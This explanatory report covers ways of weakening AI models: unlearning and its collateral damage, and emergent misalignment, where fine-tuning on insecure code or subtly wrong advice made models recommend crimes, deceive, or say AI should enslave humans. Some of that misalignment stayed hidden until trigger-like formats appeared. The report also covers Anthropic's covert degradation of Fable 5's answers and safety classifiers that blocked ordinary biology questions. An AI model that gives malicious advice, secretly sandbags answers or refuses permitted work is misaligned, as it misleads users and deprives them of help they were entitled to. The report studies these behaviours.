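Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how much this can help. They made a 3-billion-parameter model forget the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They tested it on questions at 16 distances from the disaster, from other facts about the same shuttle to other accidents and space missions. Some questions shared only a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. Others shared only the form of a target question. For example, a target question about how many seconds passed between lift-off and break-up was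 matched with a test question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

The first experiment used an existing dataset with few examples near the boundary between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. After gradient ascent with retained text, the model's accuracy fell from 44% to zero on other facts about the Challenger shuttle, from 36% to 6% on questions that resembled the target only in form, and from 86% to 64% on general knowledge. After RMU, the model could not say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

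The team then wrote new training data whose retained examples varied in how closely they resembled the facts to be forgotten, including some that shared their words or form. Average accuracy on all the retained questions was 51.1% before unlearning. After gradient ascent, it was 23.8% with the old data and 45.2% with the new data. The new data also improved forgetting, reducing the share of facts that the model revealed under at least one wording from 16% to 4%. Most methods improved in retention, forgetting or both, but after RMU the model still revealed every fact under at least one wording.

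This seems to contradict what RMU's developers found, which was that the model relearned the dangerous knowledge when the retained text was too close to the target. The difference in targets probably explains the conflict. Peleg and colleagues were removing 25 separate facts about one event, which someone can list in full. No such list exists for virology, where a passage on how a vaccine works may also help explain how a virus escapes it.

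Repairing the damage after unlearning works badly. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the questions it had failed. This restored many of the answers, but the model also began to respond harmfully to 10% or 90% of the harmful prompts, depending on the training objective. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retained text and repeating the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions with useless answers went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. After every round, the search found a new set of questions that the model failed almost completely.

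### Protecting chosen directions in the network

If overlapping directions cause the damage, a developer could forbid unlearning to touch the directions that harmless knowledge uses. Ronchetti's method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, works this way. It collects the main directions of the model's activity on harmless questions in a matrix V, then filters every change to the weights, ΔW:

permitted change = ΔW × (I − V·Vᵀ)

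The bracket turns any vector that lies along the protected directions into zero, so the layer's response to it cannot change.

On held-out pairs from ConceptGuard, protected unlearning cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%. The model still accepted every harmless request, as it had before. This test could not show whether its answers to those requests got worse, because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, without checking whether it is right.

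The method also removed little knowledge. Qwen's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they have already learned. SmolLM3, which had complied with almost 99% of the harmful requests before unlearning, kept complying afterwards.

The exception was Granite, a model with 3 billion parameters. One version of the method lowered its hazardous score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Since guessing scores 25% on both tests, the comparison is:

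hazardous knowledge lost = (38.4 − 28.1) ÷ (38.4 − 25) ≈ 77%

general knowledge lost = (52.4 − 32.3) ÷ (52.4 − 25) ≈ 73%

The model lost general knowledge almost as thoroughly as hazardous knowledge. Protecting more directions preserved some of the general knowledge, but it preserved the hazardous knowledge too. In every configuration where the hazardous score fell substantially, the general score also fell.

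The mathematical guarantee is sound, but it covers only the activity that the chosen harmless questions produce in the protected layers. Those questions mostly concerned everyday subjects with a criminal side, such as social engineering and disinformation, whereas MMLU tests history, law and mathematics. A developer could add more questions, but each addition further limits the changes unlearning can make to the model.

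### Skills that support other skills

These experiments mostly removed facts or topics. A broad skill is harder to isolate because it improves performance on tasks that look quite different. The case of Opus 5 suggests that a company that withheld training to keep a model from hacking might also have to limit its ordinary programming ability, which is one of the main reasons customers buy the model. Similarly, to prevent training on non-viral proteins from restoring a protein model's viral predictions, a developer would have to make the model worse at proteins in general.

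### Which targets come out most cleanly

The easiest target is a narrow body of facts with its own vocabulary and few links to other knowledge. Peleg and colleagues chose the Salem witch trials as a case where they expected few side effects, and the Challenger disaster as a harder one because it belongs to the wider history of spaceflight. The experiments with Spanish and English stories showed that a foreign language is also fairly easy to separate.

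Removing knowledge of biological weapons does moderate damage to related abilities, since RMU spared most general biology but not virology. A developer who is willing to give up virology in a general-purpose model can therefore remove a good deal of surface knowledge about these weapons with little harm to the rest of biology. No unlearning method reliably does this while preserving medical virology.

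Offensive computer security is the worst candidate, because defenders need the same knowledge and the skill also grows out of ordinary programming.

A subject's name is only a rough guide to how much related abilities will suffer, because models organise their knowledge differently. In ConceptGuard, automation was among the three concepts that a small Qwen model separated best under three of the four unlearning methods, but among the three that Llama-3.1-8B separated worst under all four. A developer therefore has to test the model it plans to release, with free-form questions about the subjects closest to the target.

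## Can training a model to do badly at one thing change its behaviour elsewhere?

It can, at least when the training consists of bad answers presented as ordinary help. Researchers have fine-tuned models to write unsafe code or give wrong advice about car maintenance, and some of these models then recommended crimes when asked about something else. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, with misalignment meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. The effect is much stronger in some models than in others.

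Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of related knowledge described in the previous section, because the model may know as much as before but lie more often or give dangerous advice.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models about other things.

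Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one model said AI should enslave humans, and that another answer suggested a user poison her husband. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

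The team also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. These models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code models did. However, an insecure-code model still refused to provide a recipe for napalm. Its training had therefore done something other than remove its refusals.

### When the user asks for insecure code

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes two control datasets that Betley and colleagues used. The first paired the same programming requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned.

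The second control is more informative because its models learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the code implies about whoever wrote it. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, but adding the same flaws to someone's project without telling them looks malicious.

In the follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues found an exception when they took the eight standard test questions for emergent misalignment and added wording like that of the training requests, including a note that the answer was for a class. GPT-4.1 models from the second control gave misaligned answers to these versions 7.1% of the time on average, but almost never to the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, and GPT-4o from the second control reached only 0.3%. A legitimate reason therefore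 prevented most of the effect, but some of it remained in GPT-4.1 and appeared when the questions resembled the training requests.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

A model that has become less capable might also give bad advice, so the experiments need a separate check on ability. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four large models, with secure code as the control. Another model graded the answers to the eight standard questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

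| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the insecure-code models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the check used only 228 questions, and two models scored about 2.3 points lower, so a small loss is possible. A loss that small could hardly explain drops of 25 points or more in alignment.

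Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 11 points, about a third of the 32 points it fell after fine-tuning on insecure code. Some of the change in that model may therefore come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

### Wrong advice in eight fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

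Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The researchers used a fairly strict definition of misalignment, counting only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

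Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers had the same effect. The model received only a score for each answer it wrote, so it had no malicious text to copy.

A dataset can have this effect even if only part of it is bad. When a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, the model became mildly misaligned. With code, at least three quarters of the examples had to be insecure.

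### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical words, to look for features in GPT-4o that had become more active after training on wrong answers. The feature with the most influence on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

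Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Such characters would plausibly give bad health advice, so strengthening them is an easy way for the model to lower its loss on the bad answers. But this also strengthens the characters' other behaviours. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task, which fits this account.

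In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers traced the features to web pages about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 ordinary prompts were to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead instructed a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference.

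Format also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The steering experiments are good evidence that certain features can cause the behaviour, while the distance measurements show that fine-tuning does not produce it equally across prompts. A persona that becomes stronger mainly on prompts similar to the training data would fit both findings. However, the distance result relies on harmfulness scores from a language model, which correlated only moderately with a human's (0.60).

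### How easily retraining reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of examples used as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had evidently suppressed the general bad behaviour more than it suppressed the habit of writing insecure code.

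Two later studies make this look less reassuring. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. OpenAI used different data and a different model, so its result may still hold.

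Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Afterwards, the model passed the standard test for misalignment. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure-code training, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from an unmodified model.

Mixing good examples into the bad ones hid far more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to use the Python format.

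### Why the results differ between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open-weight models, fine-tuning each on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions from the field that the model had trained on. For each behaviour they calculated:

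shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model behaves badly every time. If a model deceived in half of the tests before training and in three quarters afterwards, the shift would be 0.5.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift. Model size did not predict which models were vulnerable, although the first experiments had suggested that larger ones might be.

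There are reasons to be cautious about both extreme results. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of its network unchanged, which could explain why its behaviour elsewhere didn't change. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

Training on the original insecure-code dataset produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, averaged over these models. The same models became more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18, which a developer who relied on the standard questions would have missed.

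Those questions can also make a harmless model look misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological tastes, 4.5% did. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious.

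*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more readily between subjects than between types of task. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject tended to be a bad tutor in others, but the effect was much weaker when the task changed.

### Bad answers in one domain and good answers elsewhere

A developer who wanted a model to fail at one subject would presumably train it to answer well on everything else. Dubiński and colleagues ran two experiments close to this design, though they were studying ways to prevent misalignment.

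In the first, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall. But it did give misaligned answers to some questions about fishing and the sea that didn't involve recipes. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

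In the second experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions. Every example included an instruction to answer trivia wrongly but handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. When tested with the same instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers to about 12% of the standard questions, which are not trivia. The rate was about 22% when another model had written the wrong answers used for training. Without the instruction, the model passed the standard test.

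Nobody has tested whether the result for fish also holds for virology. If it does, a model trained to give bad answers about weapons might also become untrustworthy on vaccines, even though general tests found nothing wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A test of a commercial model shows how irrelevant words can affect a skill. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike varied the instructions before each task by adding details that had no bearing on the work, such as that the code was for a company based in Taiwan. It tried 121 variations, ran each task five times per variation, and had a language model judge the security of the code.

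Without any added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the figures give 43%:

(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.43

The Tibet figure alone is not strong evidence. The model gave 50 × 5 = 250 answers for each variation. If the answers were independent, a gap this large between two variations would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike's better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

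CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It hypothesises that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. The company says it lacks the information to test this. A proper test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with a version without the political training.

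### Which ways of weakening a model carry this risk

One possible way to weaken a model in a domain is to train it on false but plausible answers about that domain. The experiments on insecure code and wrong advice bear most directly on this method, although they did not try to make a model safer by weakening it. The method would closely resemble OpenAI's training on subtly wrong health advice. Rewarding a model for failing at hacking tasks would resemble the experiment with o3-mini. Leaving those tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, gives the model no bad behaviour to learn.

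Some unlearning methods use wrong answers. Deeb and Roger tested one, and Ko and colleagues tested another that uses random answers. Random answers may not resemble those of a malicious assistant, so the side effects could be weaker, but a developer would have to check. The nearest evidence on unlearning comes from *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025). The study removed two models' refusals on one topic and found that the models also refused less on others, although it removed a safeguard rather than an ability.

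Neither filtering nor gradient routing teaches a model to deceive users. A filtered model may give dangerous medical advice out of ignorance, as Rathi and Radford's did about botulism, but that does not imply that it will become dishonest about money or computer security. Training a filtered model to refuse also differs from training it to mislead, because when the model refuses, the user can see that it is not helping.

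These experiments did not test filtering or gradient routing, so they don't show whether either method leaves a model's general behaviour unchanged. A developer could check by comparing the weakened model with an ordinary one on honesty and safety in unrelated fields. The fish recipes are a reason to repeat the test with harmless questions that mention the target domain.

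## Can a deployed model be weakened only for certain requests?

A developer can weaken a deployed model for selected requests as long as it runs the model on its own servers. A classifier picks out requests in the target domain, and the system refuses them, hands them to a weaker model or makes the main model answer less well. In June 2026 Anthropic chose the last option for requests about building frontier language models, without telling users when their requests were affected. A day later, after an outcry, it announced that it would openly hand those requests to a weaker model instead.

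None of these methods removes the ability, so anyone who gets past the classifier or steals the weights has the full model.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic trains its safety classifiers on examples based on written rules that define each restricted domain. A test that takes less compute can run first. On Claude Opus 5, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious ones to a further check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

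When a request to Claude Fable 5 was flagged in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice of the switch. When software that called Fable 5 directly sent a flagged request, it received a refusal with a reason, unless its developers had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer.

After a handover, the user gets roughly the ability of the second model. Anthropic measured the cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because a classifier interrupted 20.9% of its attempts and Opus 4.8 had to finish them. If the uninterrupted attempts scored as well as Mythos 5 did on average, the interrupted ones scored:

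(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) ÷ 0.209 ≈ 70%

Both models did much better than that on the test as a whole. The classifier may have interrupted the harder tasks, or changing models partway through may itself hurt performance.

### Changing the prompt, the internal activity or the weights

The remaining option is to let the main model answer but make it worse at the task. Anthropic named three methods for Fable 5: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not explain how it used them or which were in use at launch, but each has a usual implementation.

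Prompt modification changes the model's input. The system might add an instruction to give only general advice, or cut details out of the user's request. This is the simplest method, but the model's answer may reveal the added instruction.

A steering vector changes the model's internal activity while it is answering. At a chosen layer, the system adds a fixed vector v to the vector h that represents each token:

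new h = h + a × v

One common way to find v is to run the model on examples of two kinds of behaviour, such as careless and careful work, and take the difference in average internal activity between them. The number a sets the strength, and at zero the model behaves normally. OpenAI's researchers did much the same when they strengthened the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. RMU, the unlearning method, also disrupts internal activity, but by permanently changing the weights.

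Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. In LoRA, the best-known version, the extra weights form two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the system adds to an original matrix W:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one copy of the large model and apply the extra weights only to flagged requests.

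A developer could weaken a model this way by training the extra weights on poor answers about the target domain. That would resemble the training on subtly wrong advice that made models broadly misaligned. The extra weights would affect only flagged requests, but the model's answers to them might become dishonest as well as weak. In the original wording quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected its limits to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making the model less effective at frontier AI development.

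Changing a model while it runs can also disrupt its thinking more generally. Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic did not report which method caused the failures.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic promised to inform users whenever one of these classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8. A fourth restriction appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered the development of frontier large language models, such as work on pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

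For these requests, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would not switch to another model and that the limits would "not be visible to the user". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The limit was narrow for most customers, as those figures suggest. But the figures do not show how many of the affected requests would really concern frontier development. The limit might also have covered much of the work of a small laboratory that trains language models.

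Anthropic gave two main reasons in the system card. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. It also noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Such terms mostly restrain companies that intend to follow them, while a technical limit restrains other companies too.

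After the outcry, a spokesperson gave Fortune a third reason, that the safeguards also protected the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). In a statement to The Register, reported by Silicon Canals, the company described the intended scope as data pipelines for frontier-scale models and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. This scope is narrower than the examples in the system card, so even a careful reader could not have known exactly which work the limit covered.

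### Why hide it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, and the company said this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags).

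Weakened answers are harder to probe than announced refusals. If every blocked request produces a notice, an attacker can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and can automate the search. A developer can prevent this by having the classifier also flag requests that merely resemble the forbidden ones, but then it catches more harmless work. An answer that is only somewhat worse than it could have been gives the attacker no clear signal that the request was flagged.

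It is less certain how long the secret would have held. Some commentators expected a well-resourced rival to study the answers and learn to recognise the weakened ones. Others replied that a rival who had never seen the full model do such work would have nothing to compare them with. But Anthropic had announced the policy, so a rival would have known to look for weakened answers.

The explanation also doesn't account for why Anthropic used visible limits against people who want to build weapons or break into networks. If hidden limits resist attack better, they should be most useful there. Anthropic may have had good reason to use visible ones, since a doctor or network administrator who acted on a secretly weakened answer could do serious harm, and those two classifiers affected far more users.

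### The outcry and the reversal

The critics included advocates of open models and AI safety researchers, who often disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is by definition misaligned. He accepted the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity as consistent, but asked why requests about AI research did not go through the same kind of classifier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

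On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced that users would see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and that software calling the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. It revised the system card the next day. The restriction remained in place (Engadget, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

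The visible version was less precise. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One user reported online that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the user would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Arguments over limiting help with AI development

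Anthropic made the limit visible, but the case for restricting this work at all still depends on how much the model would help a less careful developer. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test of software engineering, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A rival limited to the other two models would therefore have lost substantial capability. But Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The limit may have slowed other developers, but probably not by much.

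Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, thought Anthropic's policy restricted the wrong people. Anthropic let its own staff use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which he thought would keep the frontier advancing and concentrate power. He proposed that the leading laboratory should not use its top model for such work, but that everyone else could. That would slow the leader, but it would also help developers with weaker safeguards catch up, which Anthropic wanted to avoid. The disagreement is largely about whether one company far ahead is more dangerous than several close together.

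Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors, even if its motives are partly commercial, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal. This argument is persuasive when applied to competitors, but less so when applied to academics and safety researchers, who may be doing similar work without competing with anyone.

The boundary is hard to draw because these groups use mostly the same tools. A researcher who studies whether safer pretraining data makes a model safer needs a pretraining system, and so does a company building a rival to Claude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes fears that the restrictions would obstruct academic research. While the limit was hidden, safety researchers could not tell whether it affected them, and some hesitated to use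 Fable 5 at all.

Hiding the limit made every other problem worse. Users couldn't see the classifier's mistakes to report them, so Anthropic would have received little of the feedback it needed to make the classifier more precise. The company could also have widened the restriction later without outsiders noticing. And because any disappointing answer might have been deliberately weakened, users had reason to doubt correct answers too. Visible handovers remove most of these objections, but not the ones about where the boundary lies and who decides that.

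### When a classifier catches harmless requests

When a developer weakens a model through a classifier, most of the spillover comes from misclassified requests. The main model's ability in biology is unchanged, but some students who ask about biology get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

A pseudonymous tester measured how often Fable 5's safety classifier blocks harmless questions, using the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects (*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*). The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

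| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifier blocked elementary biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The evidence is weaker that it blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasises. With 15 questions each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 5% of the time. The test also covered only one configuration, which Anthropic could change at any time.

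Unlearning with RMU mostly spared general biology, whereas the classifier blocked every introductory biology question. It blocked no mathematics or philosophy questions, but none in 45 is still compatible with a true block rate of up to about 6%.

Fable 5 showed a similar result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave it 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifiers must have stopped at least that share of the exam.

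False positives are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 requests really belong to the restricted domain, and that a classifier catches nearly all of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

mistaken share of flags = 50 ÷ (50 + 3) ≈ 94%

A classifier that is wrong about only one harmless request in 200 would still be wrong about most of the requests it flagged.

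Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the model returned in July, after a suspension caused by US export controls, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked a recently reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic lists debugging among the harmless uses it does not intend to block.

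### Finding and repairing the errors

In August Anthropic updated the biology classifier without changing the main model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks, and biology-related handovers fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

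The 85% figure covers all biology handovers, both correct and mistaken. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new version of the classifier misses, reporting only that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology.

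Even so, visible misclassification is much easier to find and repair than damage inside a model. The person affected sees it happen, and the developer can count the flags, adjust the rules or exempt a trusted user. Ko and colleagues, by contrast, had to search deliberately to find the gaps that unlearning had left in the model's knowledge, and filling them brought back some harmful behaviour.

Users can miss even a visible switch between models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. The hidden limit would have left no such entry. Anthropic could have counted the requests it weakened, but it would have had to identify those weakened by mistake without help from the users who sent them.

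## Do developers have reason to weaken their models?

Developers have some reason to weaken their models, but the developer of a closed model can usually do better by keeping the ability and restricting who can use it. A less dangerous model needs to block fewer requests and gives governments less cause to intervene. However, security staff and scientists need many of the abilities that make a model dangerous, and rivals sell those abilities or give them away. Anthropic's choices shifted during 2026. In July it offered the public a model that it had deliberately given no practice at hacking. By October it was offering Claude Opus 5.5, which it called its "most capable cyber model yet", and blocking fewer requests from vetted users. The case for weakening is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers cannot restrict who uses them.

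### Fewer interruptions for ordinary customers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. Classifiers also intervened less often on Opus 5 in a run of Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 hard tasks in programming, science and engineering. According to the system card, they flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls, spread over 4% of its attempts, compared with 42% of Fable 5's calls, spread over 26% of its attempts. After a flag, the older Opus 4.8 took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a classifier on these tasks.

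The two comparisons differ in scope, since the 85% forecast covers only cyber classifiers while the Frontier-Bench tasks include computational biology. Anthropic does not report which classifiers fired. Some of the difference may come from Opus 5's looser biology safeguards.

The interruptions probably lowered Fable 5's score. It scored 33.7% on Frontier-Bench, compared with 44.4% for Opus 5 and 18.7% for Opus 4.8. If the interrupted attempts went as well as Opus 4.8's usually do, the rest scored:

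(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 39%

On that assumption, the blocks lowered Fable 5's score by about five points. Opus 5 would have scored higher even without the blocks, at half the price, but five points is a noticeable loss for a company's best public model.

Anthropic also relaxed its policy, so we can't conclude that Opus 5 got looser blocks because it was weaker. Fable 5's classifier blocked searches for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Opus 5's classifier allows these searches for every user, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure programs. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need, as well as exploit-writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). In Anthropic's tests, the new classifiers caught nearly as large a share of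 harmful requests as Fable 5's.

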